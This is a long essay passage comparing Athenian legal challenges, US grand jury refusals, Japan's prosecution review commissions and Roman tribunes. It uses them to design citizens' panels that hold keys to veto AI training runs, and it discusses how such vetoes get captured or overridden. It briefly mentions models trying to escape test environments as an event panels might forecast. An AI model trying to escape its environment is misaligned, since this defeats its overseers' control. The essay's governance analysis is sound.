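Athenian jurors did not always stick to the law. After Philip of Macedon defeated Athens in 338 BC, the politician Hyperides proposed freeing slaves and making citizens of foreign residents to help defend the city. An opponent took him to court for it. According to a later biography, Hyperides replied that the Macedonian weapons had kept him from seeing the laws, and the jurors acquitted him. Their decision may well have been sensible, but it had little basis in law. Over the fourth century, the accepted grounds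 for a suit also widened from breaking a particular law to breaking the principles behind the laws, and finally to being bad for Athens. A citizens' panel limited to published grounds could also begin to go beyond them, especially if it never had to give reasons.

The suit also needed somebody willing to bring it. In 406 BC the assembly wanted to try eight generals together, in a single vote, for failing to rescue sailors after a sea battle. A citizen named Euryptolemus and a few others challenged this as illegal. The crowd shouted that it was outrageous to stop the people from doing what they wanted, and the challengers withdrew after one speaker proposed judging them by the same vote as the generals. The assembly condemned all eight generals and executed the six who were in Athens. The Athenians soon regretted it, but no jury had had the chance to stop them. An engineer who wanted to warn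 a citizens' panel about her employer might face similar pressure to stay silent, so the panel would need a way to hear from her without revealing her name.

Historians know of 35 of these suits between 403 and 322 BC, less than one every two years. Hansen catalogued them in 1974, and later scholars such as Yunis cite cases by his numbers. The true total must be much higher, because one politician, Aristophon, boasted of seventy-five acquittals. Even if he was exaggerating, the catalogue probably holds only a small part of the courts' work, and many of its cases survive because a famous orator spoke in them, so we can't use it to calculate how often jurors annulled a decree. Jurors also left no reasons for their verdicts, so we often can't tell whether they were judging the law, the policy or the man. The Athenian case shows that a large state could give people drawn by lot the power to block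 and keep functioning for most of a century, but it provides much less evidence about whether they used that power wisely.

### Why grand juries nearly always said yes

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution generally bars the federal government from trying anyone for a serious crime unless a grand jury approves the charge or the accused waives the requirement. Federal courts draw grand jurors at random from local residents, mostly using voter lists. Twelve jurors must vote for the charge however many attend, so blocking it takes twelve jurors when all twenty-three are present but only five when sixteen are.

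The jurors decide whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, not whether she is guilty. *Criminal Case Tracker Observations on Year One* (Salky 2026), a study for an association of defence lawyers, points out that only the prosecutor may present evidence to them. The judge and the suspect's lawyer take no part.

So a grand jury has the power to approve charges, and for decades it almost always approved them. Sol Wachtler, a New York judge, said that any good prosecutor could get a grand jury to indict a ham sandwich. In 2016 federal grand juries indicted about 55,000 people and refused to indict six, according to Pew Research Center figures in Davis Vanguard's *Federal Grand Juries Defy ‘Rubber Stamp’ Reputation* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the most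 refusals in any year of the last decade of published figures was 23, in 2007.

Grand juries may approve nearly every case out of habit, or because prosecutors bring them only strong ones. In Mondaq's *Grand Juries*, a law firm argues that prosecutors were dropping weak cases before they reached a grand jury, and notes that between 2020 and 2023 they declined 22 to 26 per cent of the matters that investigators sent them. The approval rate alone cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, someone would have to send grand juries a batch of weak cases.

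Since 2025 the Justice Department may have done roughly that. The firm thinks grand juries now see cases that career prosecutors would have dropped, because political appointees have bypassed the department's internal review.

### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the Trump administration sent a surge of federal officers into Washington, and prosecutors charged many of those arrested with assaulting an officer or threatening the president. Just Security's *Zero Evidence* reports that grand jurors had rejected at least eight of these charges by September. In one case, prosecutors accused Sean Dunn of throwing a turkey sandwich at a federal officer.

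These refusals were not rare locally. Over about eight weeks that autumn, the government brought 95 cases by criminal complaint, which starts a case before a grand jury has seen it. Eight refusals would be about one for every twelve of those cases, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same people.

They also refused to charge several people whom the president regards as enemies. In December, two grand juries in Virginia declined to indict Letitia James, New York's attorney general, who had sued Trump. In February 2026, a Washington grand jury declined to indict six Democratic members of Congress over a video urging service members to reject unlawful orders, according to Axios' *Dems slam Trump admin after grand jury refuses to indict lawmakers* (2026). On October 27, another grand jury refused to charge Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide who had testified about Trump's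 conduct on the day of the Capitol riot. Because grand juries meet in secret, Richer and Tucker's *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter.

Just Security counted at least 18 publicly reported refusals by July 20, 2026, and Hutchinson's case brings the total to at least 19. This total is not comparable with the official figure of six for 2016. As Salky explains, the old official figures covered only refusals that led prosecutors to bring no charges at all, while the new count includes people whom prosecutors went on to charge with something else. The new count also misses every refusal that stayed secret. Salky looked for refusals in the first year of Trump's second term and could confirm them in only 13 cases, all from three of the country's 94 federal court districts. He could not find any in the Los Angeles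 court records, although the Los Angeles Times had reported several in the city.

Jeanine Pirro, the chief federal prosecutor in Washington, blames the refusals on the jurors' politics. Newsday reported that when a grand jury would not indict a person accused of threatening to kill the president, she called it "the essence of a politicized jury". Washington votes overwhelmingly for Democrats, so she may be partly right about some of the jurors. But politics does not explain everything. A Virginia grand jury approved two charges against James Comey, the former FBI director, and refused a third, which suggests that its members were at least reading the charges separately. Trial juries, which must be unanimous, were also unconvinced by many of the cases that reached trial. Of the thirteen jury trials Salky lists for assaulting or impeding officers enforcing immigration law, ten ended in acquittal,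 including one in western Kentucky.

Trial jurors apply a stricter standard than grand jurors, so an acquittal does not prove that a grand jury should have refused the charge. But the Justice Department's manual tells prosecutors to bring a charge only if they will probably have enough evidence to convict. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) reasonably concludes that a prosecutor who can't show probable cause, even with no defence lawyer in the room, has probably ignored that rule.

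The recent record is encouraging about jurors' courage. Ordinary people heard only one side of a case, sometimes a case the president wanted, and refused to approve it. Secrecy must have helped, since nobody outside the room could tell who had voted which way. The jurors' competence is harder to judge, because they gave no reasons and most of the cases involved familiar questions, such as whether somebody had hit or threatened someone.

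### When the prosecutors came back

After a refusal, prosecutors could drop the case, look for a charge that needed no grand jury, or ask again, since federal law let them take the same case to a new grand jury. They made a second request in at least five cases.

| Case | After the first refusal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Sidney Reid, accused of assault while filming an arrest | Two more refusals | Prosecutors brought a lesser charge, and a jury acquitted her |
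| Letitia James, accused of mortgage fraud | A second refusal a week later | The government is trying to revive an earlier indictment |
| A Washington man named Wilson, accused of illegally possessing a firearm | Another grand jury indicted him | The case ended in dismissal |
| Kevontae Stewart, accused of illegally possessing a firearm | A local grand jury indicted him | A judge allowed the indictment to stand |
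| The "Broadview Six", protesters near Chicago | A third attempt produced an indictment | Prosecutors dropped the case |

So persistence worked in three of the five, at least for a time. The real rate may well be higher, because a second request that succeeds attracts less attention than one that fails. The first refusal in the Wilson case came to light only because a judge mentioned it in an order about somebody else. Just Security's *Federal Criminal Cases Dismissed in the District of Columbia* (2026) dates the end of the Wilson case to April 2026.

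Some of this is chance, since a request that can go to new panels is more likely to get past one of them. But transcripts from the Broadview case showed that the prosecutor had also vouched for the case, spoken to jurors outside the room and excused one who disagreed. She still needed twelve votes after excusing that juror, but she had removed someone who might have persuaded the others. Prosecutors dropped the remaining charges in May 2026.

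In James's case, by contrast, the first grand jury indicted her. That was in October 2025, after Trump forced out the chief prosecutor, who had declined to charge her. A judge threw out the indictment because the prosecutor's replacement, Lindsey Halligan, was serving unlawfully. Two later grand juries then refused to charge James. Grand jury secrecy makes it impossible to know why the first one agreed, and ABA Journal notes that it is unclear even how similar the successive presentations were. The government has appealed the dismissal of the first indictment, and the case was still unresolved in late November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Chief Vows 'We Will Not Back Down'*.

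The Justice Department's manual requires a district's chief prosecutor to approve a second request for a charge that a grand jury has refused. This rule is of little use if the chief prosecutor is the one who wants the charge. The chief prosecutor in Los Angeles reportedly told his lawyers to take failed cases to new grand juries.

Prosecutors can also avoid the grand jury. They do not need its approval to charge someone with a misdemeanour, a less serious crime. After a grand jury refused to indict Dunn for a felony, prosecutors charged him with misdemeanour assault, as CBS News reported, and a trial jury acquitted him. In October 2026 prosecutors began a case against two former FBI officials with a criminal complaint that accused them of lying to Congress. A magistrate judge dismissed the case on November 2 and said the prosecutors seemed not to want to face a grand jury, according to KJZZ's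 *Judge accuses DOJ of 'weaponization,' tosses case against ex-FBI officials* (2026). He added that nothing prevented them from going to one now.

A developer could treat a citizens' panel the same way, though this is an inference. If the panel refused a run, the developer could train a slightly smaller model just under the compute limit, the equivalent of a misdemeanour charge. The limit would have to be low enough that a run beneath it was really less dangerous. A compute law would also have to track refusals, as some American courts have started to do. Federal judges in Washington and northern Illinois now require prosecutors or jurors to notify a judge whenever a grand jury refuses to indict. The Washington order followed the refusal to charge the six members of Congress, which the public knew about only because somebody had told journalists. However, notifying a judge does not make the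 refusal public or stop prosecutors from trying again.

### Japan's second vote

A US federal grand jury cannot force a case on an unwilling prosecutor, because no indictment is valid without the government's signature. In Japan, citizens do have the power to force a prosecution. Japanese prosecutors usually drop a case unless they are almost certain to win, and courts convict more than 99 per cent of the people charged. If prosecutors drop a case, the victim or complainant can ask a Prosecution Review Commission to reconsider it.

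Japan has had prosecution review commissions since the late 1940s and now has about 165. Each has eleven members, drawn by lot from the electoral roll. They serve for six months, and about half of them leave every three months. A simple majority can call a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone unjust, which sends the case back to the prosecutors. Eight of the eleven can go further and declare that a charge is warranted.

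Until 2009 the prosecutors could ignore both results. Under a reform that took effect that May, they normally have three months to respond after eight members vote to charge. If they refuse again or miss the deadline, the commission reviews the case a second time, with a lawyer to advise it and a chance for the prosecutors to explain themselves. If eight members again vote to charge, the court appoints private lawyers to prosecute.

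Because members leave so quickly, mostly or entirely different people usually cast the second vote. Repeating the vote therefore protects the accused, whereas in the United States it was a way round a refusal. If the public were evenly split over a case, a random group of eleven would have at least eight votes for a charge about 11 per cent of the time, but two separate groups would both do so only about 1 per cent of the time. A compute law could require a second vote of this kind for its most drastic decisions, such as stopping a run permanently, and let a single panel order only a short delay.

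The commissions have usually agreed with prosecutors. They have reviewed the cases of some 180,000 suspects and disagreed in roughly one case in ten. Prosecutors then reconsidered and charged more than 1,500 people, mostly under the old advisory system. The commissions have used their binding power much less often. By the spring of 2025 it had led to about ten prosecutions and only two final convictions, of a small-town mayor for assault and of a judo instructor whose throw had left a boy with a severe brain injury.

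It is unfair to the citizens to compare their two convictions in ten with a rate of 99 per cent. If a commission's first vote draws attention to a strong case, the prosecutors take it over, so the cases left for a second vote are those that professionals have declined twice. The citizens may also think an even chance of conviction is enough to justify a trial, which Japanese prosecutors do not. Still, a trial is a heavy burden on an innocent person, and defenders of this power should be a little troubled that it mostly produces acquittals.

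These commissions, too, keep their discussions closed. They publish a short summary of their reasons, but outsiders cannot tell how much the legal adviser influenced them. About ten cases are too few to say much about accuracy.

### Whether the powerful end up in court

Commissions have used the binding vote against powerful people. Early targets included three former presidents of the railway company JR West, over a 2005 derailment that killed 107 people, and Ichiro Ozawa, one of the most powerful politicians in the party then governing Japan. Two commissions wanted to charge Ozawa over false entries in his political fund's accounts. The courts acquitted all four.

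In Ozawa's case, the commission received a false report before its second vote. A prosecutor had questioned one of Ozawa's former aides and described an exchange that never took place. The falsehood came out during the trial because the aide had secretly recorded the interview. Nobody can say whether the eleven citizens would have voted differently without the report, but they had no way to check it. Lay keyholders would have the same difficulty with a developer's summary of its own safety tests, and a false summary might never be exposed.

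The case closest to AI concerns the Fukushima nuclear disaster. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran, and three reactors melted down. Thousands of residents accused the company's leaders of criminal negligence. In 2013 prosecutors declined to charge anyone. A commission voted in July 2014 to charge three former executives, but the prosecutors declined again. In July 2015 a new set of eleven citizens ordered the charge.

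The trial opened in Tokyo in June 2017. The lawyers acting as prosecutors blamed the three for the deaths of 44 people, mostly elderly hospital patients who did not survive the evacuation. They relied on a 2002 government assessment that a huge earthquake could happen off that coast, and on a 2008 estimate, made for the company, that the resulting tsunami could reach up to 15.7 metres. The plant stood about 10 metres above the sea. The executives had asked for more study instead of building defences at once.

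The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019. It found that the assessment was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant while they built protection. The High Court agreed in January 2023. Tsunehisa Katsumata, the former chairman, died in October 2024, which ended the case against him. In March 2025, fourteen years after the disaster, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the other two, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro.

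The citizens were not clearly wrong. The second commission thought that people who run nuclear plants must prepare even for an unlikely disaster, while the courts asked whether the danger had been definite enough to justify convicting the defendants. Judges in civil cases also disagreed with each other. In 2022 one court ordered former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the accident, and in June 2025 a higher court reversed that decision. The prosecution clearly helped by bringing internal documents and testimony about the 2008 estimate into open court, but the defendants spent years facing a charge that three courts rejected.

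So citizens can bring powerful people to court, but they cannot strengthen the evidence. McCormick's impeachment power would have the same limit because someone else would have to convict, as was the case when Roman tribunes prosecuted. This is another reason to limit accusations over compute to deliberate offences such as hiding a run.

### A charge looks back and a training run looks forward

All of these citizens judged something that somebody had already written, said or done. The TEPCO commissions came closest to judging a forecast, but they already knew that the tsunami had happened. A citizens' panel reviewing the plant in 2008 would have had to decide whether to stop a working power station because of an event that might not happen for centuries, while experts disagreed about whether to believe the 15.7-metre estimate. A panel reviewing the plan for a training run would always have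 to make this kind of decision.

Jurors also have a rule to apply. A grand juror can read the definition of assault and judge whether the evidence fits it, and she knows from ordinary life what a shove looks like. No law defines how much risk a training run may carry, and a lay key holder has no everyday experience of how a model behaves after a month of reinforcement learning.

Mistakes also have different consequences. A trial jury can still acquit someone whom a grand jury wrongly charged, but nobody holds a second hearing on a wrongly approved training run before the model exists. Wrongly refusing a charge may let a guilty person go free, though prosecutors can come back with better evidence. A developer whose run is wrongly refused may lose its place in the market. Letting a doubtful case go forward because a later court will sort it out is therefore a good habit in a grand juror but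 would be dangerous in a lay keyholder.

A grand jury may sit for months and hear many cases from the same few prosecutors, which gives jurors time to become friendly with them and stop asking questions. Drawing a new panel of keyholders for each run would avoid this.

### Trying it with something at stake

A pilot with planted faults would not show whether citizens can forecast. To test that, organisers could give panels the plans for finished runs and ask them to predict what the developer learned only later, such as whether the model tried to get out of its test environment or could break into a system that its predecessor could not. Organisers would need to use the many smaller runs that the public never hears of, because frontier runs are too few and too well known. Outside evaluators could choose a sample that includes awkward surprises as well as uneventful successes.

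Each panel would give a percentage chance for each event. To score a forecast, the organisers could count an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, then square the gap between that number and the stated chance. Lower scores are better. Suppose the event happened in 3 runs out of 20. A panel that knew only this rate and said 15 per cent every time would average 0.13. A panel that gave 60 per cent to the three bad runs and 10 per cent to the others would average 0.03. If citizens did no better than 0.13 after a week with the experts, their forecasts would add nothing to the simple rate, and the case for letting them veto runs on the basis of forecasts would be very weak. They could still be useful for checking that a developer had kept its promises.

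The organisers should give the same plans to professional evaluators and to AI developers' own staff, so that legislators know how much accuracy they would lose by giving keys to citizens. Citizens can deserve a key even if they judge the plans less accurately than experts do, since an expert may be unwilling to act on what she knows.

The criminal cases suggest some further tests:

- Give one group of panels thirty plans in a row, with serious faults in some of the early and late ones, to see whether approval becomes a habit.
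- Send every refused plan to a second panel, and tell only half of those panels about the first refusal.
- Have a well-known executive present the plan in person to some panels, and let a critic of the run answer him in only half of those sessions.

Mock refusals would not put anybody under real pressure, because they cost nobody any money. A developer could best test a panel's courage by letting it delay a real, medium-sized run by up to two weeks. The company would bring its own lawyers and engineers, and the citizens would know that a refusal would annoy some powerful people. Two weeks is roughly as long as OpenAI's pauses in 2026, so the developer should be able to bear the delay. It should commit by contract before the lottery, because if it could back out after a refusal, the panel would only be giving advice.

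## Whether those being checked can take over the veto

A contract could hold one developer to a two-week trial, but a permanent veto would also have to survive powerful people who wanted to remove it or control it themselves. In the last century of the Roman Republic, such people defeated the tribunes' veto by winning over a tribune, overriding a veto by vote or decree, using force to defy one, and finally giving the whole power to a single ruler.

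The sources may be unreliable. Plutarch and Appian were Greeks living under the emperors, and they wrote more than two hundred years after the first of these events. Caesar and Cicero lived through the later ones, but each had much to gain if people believed his version.

### A veto against the people's own law

Rome rented out much of the land it had won in war, and a law barred anyone from holding more than 500 *iugera* (roughly 300 acres) of it. Rich men evaded the limit by renting in other people's names. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to take back the excess, with compensation, and give it to poor citizens.

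According to Plutarch's *Life of Tiberius Gracchus, 1–21*, the landholders could not beat Tiberius in debate, so they turned to his friend and fellow tribune Marcus Octavius. Octavius held back at first, then gave in to influential men and vetoed the bill. He held a lot of public land himself, and refused when Tiberius offered to pay him for it with his own money. Appian, in *Civil Wars*, agrees that the landholders persuaded Octavius to veto the bill, while Mommsen thought he sincerely considered the law a bad one. They may both be right. Neither ancient writer mentions a bribe, and Octavius probably didn't need one because he shared the landholders' interests.

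In Plutarch's account, Octavius's veto made things worse for the landholders. Tiberius replaced his bill with one that paid them nothing, forbade the other magistrates to do any public business until the people had voted, and sealed the treasury. When these measures also failed, he asked the assembly to remove Octavius from office.

The assembly voted in thirty-five groups, called tribes, so eighteen had to agree. After seventeen had voted for removal, Tiberius paused the vote and begged Octavius to give in. Plutarch says Octavius wept and hesitated until he saw the rich men standing together, and then told Tiberius to do as he pleased. The next tribe also voted for removal, and Octavius was no longer a tribune.

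The accounts differ on what followed. In Plutarch, a freedman of Tiberius drags Octavius from the platform while the crowd rushes at him, but in Appian, Octavius slips away unnoticed. Plutarch says his replacement was Mucius, a dependant of Tiberius, while Appian calls the man Quintus Mummius and mentions no such tie. A surviving summary of Livy, hostile to Tiberius, says he acted in a rage and gives the land limit as 1,000 *iugera*. Appian gives it as 500, plus 250 for each son, so 1,000 may be the limit for a man with two sons.

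Tiberius defended the removal in a speech, saying that a tribune who tried to demolish the Capitol would be a bad tribune, but one who took away the people's power was no tribune at all. He argued that if a majority could elect a tribune, a unanimous vote could surely dismiss him. An opponent, Titus Annius, had already asked Tiberius whether he would also depose another tribune who spoke up for Annius at his request, and Tiberius could not answer.

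Tiberius had a better argument than Annius about Octavius but a worse one about the next tribune. Rome had no lawful way to overrule a single tribune, so the voters had to give up either the land law or the independence of the office. Under a suspensive veto like Machiavelli's, Octavius could have sent the bill to a larger body, and the assembly could have passed it without removing him. Plutarch says ordinary people as well as nobles disliked what Tiberius had done to the tribunate.

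Tiberius then stood for a second term because he feared what his enemies would do once he was a private citizen. Appian's account of the election contains a small warning about lotteries, because Octavius's replacement persuaded Rubrius, the tribune chosen by lot to preside, to hand him the job. The other tribunes objected that they should draw again, and the quarrel ran into the next day, when it became a fight. A crowd of senators and their followers beat Tiberius, who was still a tribune, to death with clubs and bits of broken bench.

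### Outbidding the reformer

In 122 BC the Senate's leaders used a cleverer method against Tiberius's brother Gaius, then in his second year as tribune. According to Plutarch's *Life of Caius Gracchus, 1–19*, they recruited one of his fellow tribunes, Livius Drusus, and asked him to please the people instead of fighting them. When Gaius proposed two new colonies for respectable citizens, Drusus proposed twelve, each with three thousand poor settlers. Gaius charged rent on the land he distributed, and Drusus offered to abolish it. The Senate backed each of Drusus's proposals, though it had attacked Gaius for pandering to the crowd.

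Drusus also vetoed Gaius's bill to give Rome's Latin allies the vote. The veto was so popular with the people that Gaius did not dare try to remove Drusus the way his brother had removed Octavius.

Drusus seems to have taken nothing for himself. He let other men manage his colonies and kept away from the money, whereas Gaius had run most of his own projects himself. An audit for bribes would have cleared Drusus, even though the people being checked had captured a tribune and used him to win over much of the public whose anger had made the tribunate dangerous to them.

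Gaius failed to win a third term, and his enemies began to repeal his laws. After a brawl in which his supporters killed a consul's servant, the Senate instructed the consul Opimius to save the city as best he could. Opimius attacked with armed men and archers, and Gaius died in the rout. The Senate later used that instruction again, and historians call it the final decree.

A developer could copy Drusus, though this is an inference. Before a panel considered its next run, it might promise free access for schools and cheap electricity for the towns around its data centres. Drawing the panel by lot would not protect against this, because its members would share the public's new goodwill. This is not obviously a problem, since people are entitled to like a company that treats them well. In Rome, the sign of trouble was that the Senate wanted to ruin Gaius more than it wanted colonies. A law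 could require developers to put such promises in a binding contract before the vote, and forbid them to make the promises conditional on the result.

### What Sulla cut

The general Lucius Cornelius Sulla twice took Rome by force and weakened the tribunes both times. In 88 BC he and his fellow consul barred them from putting a law to the people before the Senate had seen it. Appian's *Civil Wars* links this measure to the complaint that the tribunes' power had become tyrannical. After his second victory, Sulla banned anyone who served as tribune from ever holding another office, and Appian says that men of reputation and family then avoided the post.

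Appian thought the tribunes' power seemed almost destroyed. Caesar later claimed that Sulla had taken away every power except their veto. Both can be true, because a veto is weaker when nobody of any standing will risk a career to use it. Caesar also had a reason to stress Sulla's restraint, since he wanted to accuse Pompey of showing less.

The ban would work differently on citizens chosen by lot, who have no political career to lose. A similar rule, barring keyholders from jobs with AI developers for five years after serving, would remove a bribe and give them one less reason to please those developers. A lottery would still fill the seats. The law would have to provide compensation for people who lost opportunities, such as young programmers.

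The tribunes had regained their old powers by 70 BC with Pompey's help, but opinion stayed divided. Thommen describes a dialogue Cicero wrote in the late 50s BC, in which his brother Quintus argues for restrictions like Sulla's. Cicero himself argues for keeping the traditional powers, even though a hostile tribune had driven him into exile.

### Caesar, defender of the tribunes

By 50 BC Julius Caesar's command of an army in Gaul was running out, and his enemies in Rome wanted him to come home without the army. Caesar bought the support of a tribune, Gaius Curio, who had been his enemy and was deep in debt. To hide his change of sides, Curio asked for huge road-building powers that he knew he would not get, which gave him an excuse to quarrel with the friends of Caesar's rival, Pompey. He then argued that Caesar and Pompey should both give up their armies. The idea was sensible and popular,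 and the Senate backed it by 370 votes to 22, but the presiding consul dismissed the meeting and nothing came of the vote.

Curio's successors included Mark Antony and Quintus Cassius. In January 49 BC the Senate voted that Caesar must disband his army by a fixed date, and both men vetoed the motion. Caesar writes in *On the Civil Wars* that the senators then debated the veto itself and passed the final decree on 7 January. Antony and Cassius left the city and joined Caesar.

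Caesar told his soldiers that his enemies had suppressed the tribunes' veto by force of arms. Cicero, in *Letters to his Friends, Book 16*, wrote on 12 January that the Senate had expelled the two tribunes "without any violence". Neither man was present, as Caesar was at Ravenna and Cicero was outside the walls, hoping for a triumph. Cicero's translator observes that Caesar, in his own narrative of those days, wrote only that the tribunes fled, and would surely have mentioned an assault. According to a later account, however, the consuls warned the tribunes to leave for their own safety while some of Pompey's troops stood around the building. If that is true, both descriptions are fair, because the threat of force was enough to make the tribunes leave without anyone hitting them.

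Caesar overrode a tribune about three months after voicing concern for the tribunate. Pompey and the consuls had abandoned Italy, and Caesar came to Rome wanting the money in the treasury. The tribune Lucius Metellus stood in his way and cited the law. In *Plutarch's Lives* (1919 translation), Caesar replies that arms and laws have different seasons. Nobody could find the keys, so he sent for smiths to break the door. When Metellus objected again, Caesar threatened to kill him and said this was harder for him to say than to do. In Cassius Dio's *Roman History, 41.17*, soldiers cut through the bolt instead. Dio remarks that the consuls had the key, as though nobody could use an axe in its place.

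The earliest report, in Cicero's *Letters to Atticus, Book 10*, supports the main point. Curio visited Cicero in April 49 BC and told him that Caesar, in a rage, had really wanted Metellus dead. Curio was not very reliable, but he was on Caesar's side and had little reason to invent this. Caesar writes in his own history that his enemies put Metellus up to vetoing every proposal. That may also be true, and people had said the same about Curio, Antony and Cassius.

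Curio said the break-in had angered the common people so much that Caesar left Rome without daring to make a speech he had planned, but Caesar still took the money with him.

### The power without the office

In 23 BC Caesar's heir, Augustus, began counting the years in which he held tribunician power, although he was not a tribune and, as a patrician, could not become one. Tacitus says Augustus devised the title so that he could be pre-eminent without being called king or dictator. Augustus later shared the power with Agrippa, his chosen partner, and then with Tiberius, who succeeded him.

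Augustus's taking of the tribunes' power attracted little notice. *Summi fastigii vocabulum* notes that nobody knows the exact date of the law that gave it to him. He supposedly took the power to protect the common people, but it impressed them so little that they spent the next five years trying to make him consul again.

Under Augustus, all of Rome's old checks formally remained. Ordinary tribunes continued to hold office and hear appeals, like the woman's appeal against the jurist Labeo. But the emperors held the same power, along with nearly every other one. Dio's *Roman History, 53.17* explains that they took over the functions and titles of the old offices so that they would seem to rule by law.

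### What choice by lot would have stopped

| How a veto fails | Roman example | Choosing members by lot | More members and a majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody wins over a member | Octavius, Drusus, Curio | Helps until the names are known | Helps a lot against a lone blocker |
| A vote or decree overrides it | Octavius's removal, January 49 BC | Helps only if a lot also fills vacancies | Helps a little |
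| Somebody ignores it by force | Metellus | No help | Almost none |
| One ruler takes over the power | Augustus | No help | No help |

Appian says that in 133 BC the rich worked hard to elect tribunes who were hostile to Tiberius. A lottery would have made that impossible, and it would also have made it harder to groom a friendly tribune over many years. But Octavius, Drusus and Curio were all won over after they had taken office, when their names were public. A lottery gives no protection at that stage unless the members serve briefly or anonymously. A panel that sat for one run would be exposed for weeks, and McCormick's tribunes for a year.

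If any one member can block, adding members makes the veto easier to buy. Suppose there is an independent 5 per cent chance that each member can be bribed. The chance that at least one can be bribed is then about 40 per cent in a group of ten and about 93 per cent in a group of fifty-one. If blocking takes a majority, the chance that twenty-six of the fifty-one can be bribed is practically nil.

That comparison makes the majority rule look safer than it is, because a developer buying votes will usually have some supporters already. If thirty of fifty-one members would object to a run, the developer can save it by changing five minds, so the margin matters more than the size of the panel. The margin also matters more when a government overrides a veto by dismissing people. Tiberius had to remove only one man, while a government that wanted to reverse a vote of thirty to twenty-one would have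 to replace five objectors with supporters, which is more conspicuous but not impossible.

Dismissing a keyholder is much less useful if whoever forces him out cannot choose his replacement. A law could fill each vacancy from the lottery's reserve list, in a fixed order. It could also let an objection stand for its full period even if some who voted for it have left. A separate jury should decide whether a keyholder has misbehaved, so that nobody can dismiss one they are quarrelling with. This would answer Annius's question without leaving a corrupt keyholder in place forever.

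The lottery also needs guarding, as the trick with Rubrius suggests. If only 40 per cent of the public favours a run, an honest draw of fifty-one people would seldom produce a majority for it. But an official who could secretly draw ten panels and keep the most favourable one would get a majority slightly more than half the time. The organisers should therefore publish the list of eligible people first, then make one draw in public.

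None of this would have helped Metellus. If all ten tribunes had stood at the treasury door, Caesar's soldiers could still have moved them, though it would have looked worse. Numbers didn't help the 370 senators who voted with Curio either. Augustus did not have to win over or outvote any tribune, so it made no difference how Rome chose them or how many there were.

### A lock in place of an oath

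Everything here about compute is an inference from the Roman cases. A cryptographic lock would resist force in a way that the plebeians' oath could not, because soldiers who push a keyholder aside still cannot make a chip accept a signature it has not received. Whether this helps depends on what happens when the keyholder does nothing. If the treasury had opened only with Metellus's signed consent, killing him would have left it shut. If it had opened at sunset unless he signed an objection, killing him at noon would have let it open. So a lock protects an approval key much better than it protects a veto with a deadline. Someone holding the panel prisoner could still force its members to sign, but he would have to find most of them and keep them alive.

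Pausing the countdown would give a veto some of the same protection, provided a court, rather than the developer or the government, decided when the panel could not meet freely.

The lock protects much less against a government acting through the law. Chips check each signature against a list of authorised keys, and whoever can change that list has more power than any keyholder. A legislature could dismiss the panel, appoint a new one and order the manufacturer to accept the new keys. It could also require data centres to replace the locked hardware. Even without a new law, a state with enough time and engineers might defeat the lock itself.

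One possible defence is to require the outgoing panel's signature for any change to the list of keyholders. The government could not then replace the keyholders on its own, but neither could anybody else, so a panel that a developer had captured could stay in place indefinitely, which is the situation Tiberius complained about. A better compromise would give control of the list to several bodies that the government does not appoint, and delay every change by ninety days. A government could still replace the panel for future runs, but doing so would not help it rescue a run that the panel had just stopped.

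The lock might also change the kind of attack people try. Caesar used axes openly and lost some of his popularity as a result. If force no longer works, somebody determined to start a run will look for quieter methods, and the quietest is to acquire the panel's powers by law, as Augustus acquired the tribunes' powers. A statute might let a minister exercise the panel's powers whenever it cannot reach a quorum, as a sensible precaution against an epidemic. If the same minister also decides when the panel meets, he controls its key, and the citizens may go on meeting for years without noticing.

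### Seeing it early

Votes are a poor guide to whether somebody has captured a panel. Nearly the whole Senate supported Curio's best-known proposal, and Octavius may have sincerely opposed the land law. An investigator would have learned more from their finances, since Octavius held land that the bill would take and Curio had debts he could not pay. Members of a compute panel should disclose their debts and any holdings their decisions could affect before they see any plan. An independent office should check again during their service and for some years afterwards, because a company could reward them after they leave.

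Contacts with members are worth recording too. Plutarch says Octavius was reluctant to use his veto until influential men began to plead with him. A log of everyone who approached a member about a run would show that kind of lobbying while it was happening, provided members reported the contacts.

The anti-corruption office could test whether members report bribes. It would warn the whole panel at the start that it might be tested, then have agents offer favours to some members. If five of the fifty-one would stay silent about such an offer, approaching twenty members at random would catch at least one of the five about 93 per cent of the time. The warning would probably do more good than the test, because a member offered a real bribe could never be sure it wasn't a test. Some people would find being tested this way insulting and refuse to serve, so the office should do it sparingly.

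An override is easier to see coming. The signs would include:

- dismissals or a change in the panel's rules while an objection is pending;
- seats that stay empty when there are people on the reserve list;
- a shorter deadline, a smaller staff budget or a growing list of exempt runs.

Any of these could have an innocent explanation, and timing is the best way to judge. Shortening the deadline a year before any dispute is probably routine, but a legislature that shortens it the week after a refusal is probably helping the developer.

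To detect a takeover like Augustus's, somebody should count how many people control the keys, rather than how many keys there are. A run may need three signatures, from a regulator, an auditor and a citizens' panel. If one minister appoints the regulator, pays the auditor and chooses the panel's staff, the three signatures provide little more of a check than one would. A public register could show who appoints, pays and can dismiss each keyholder, and who can sign in the keyholder's absence. It should also record every change with its date, a record no one can now supply for the law that gave Augustus his power.
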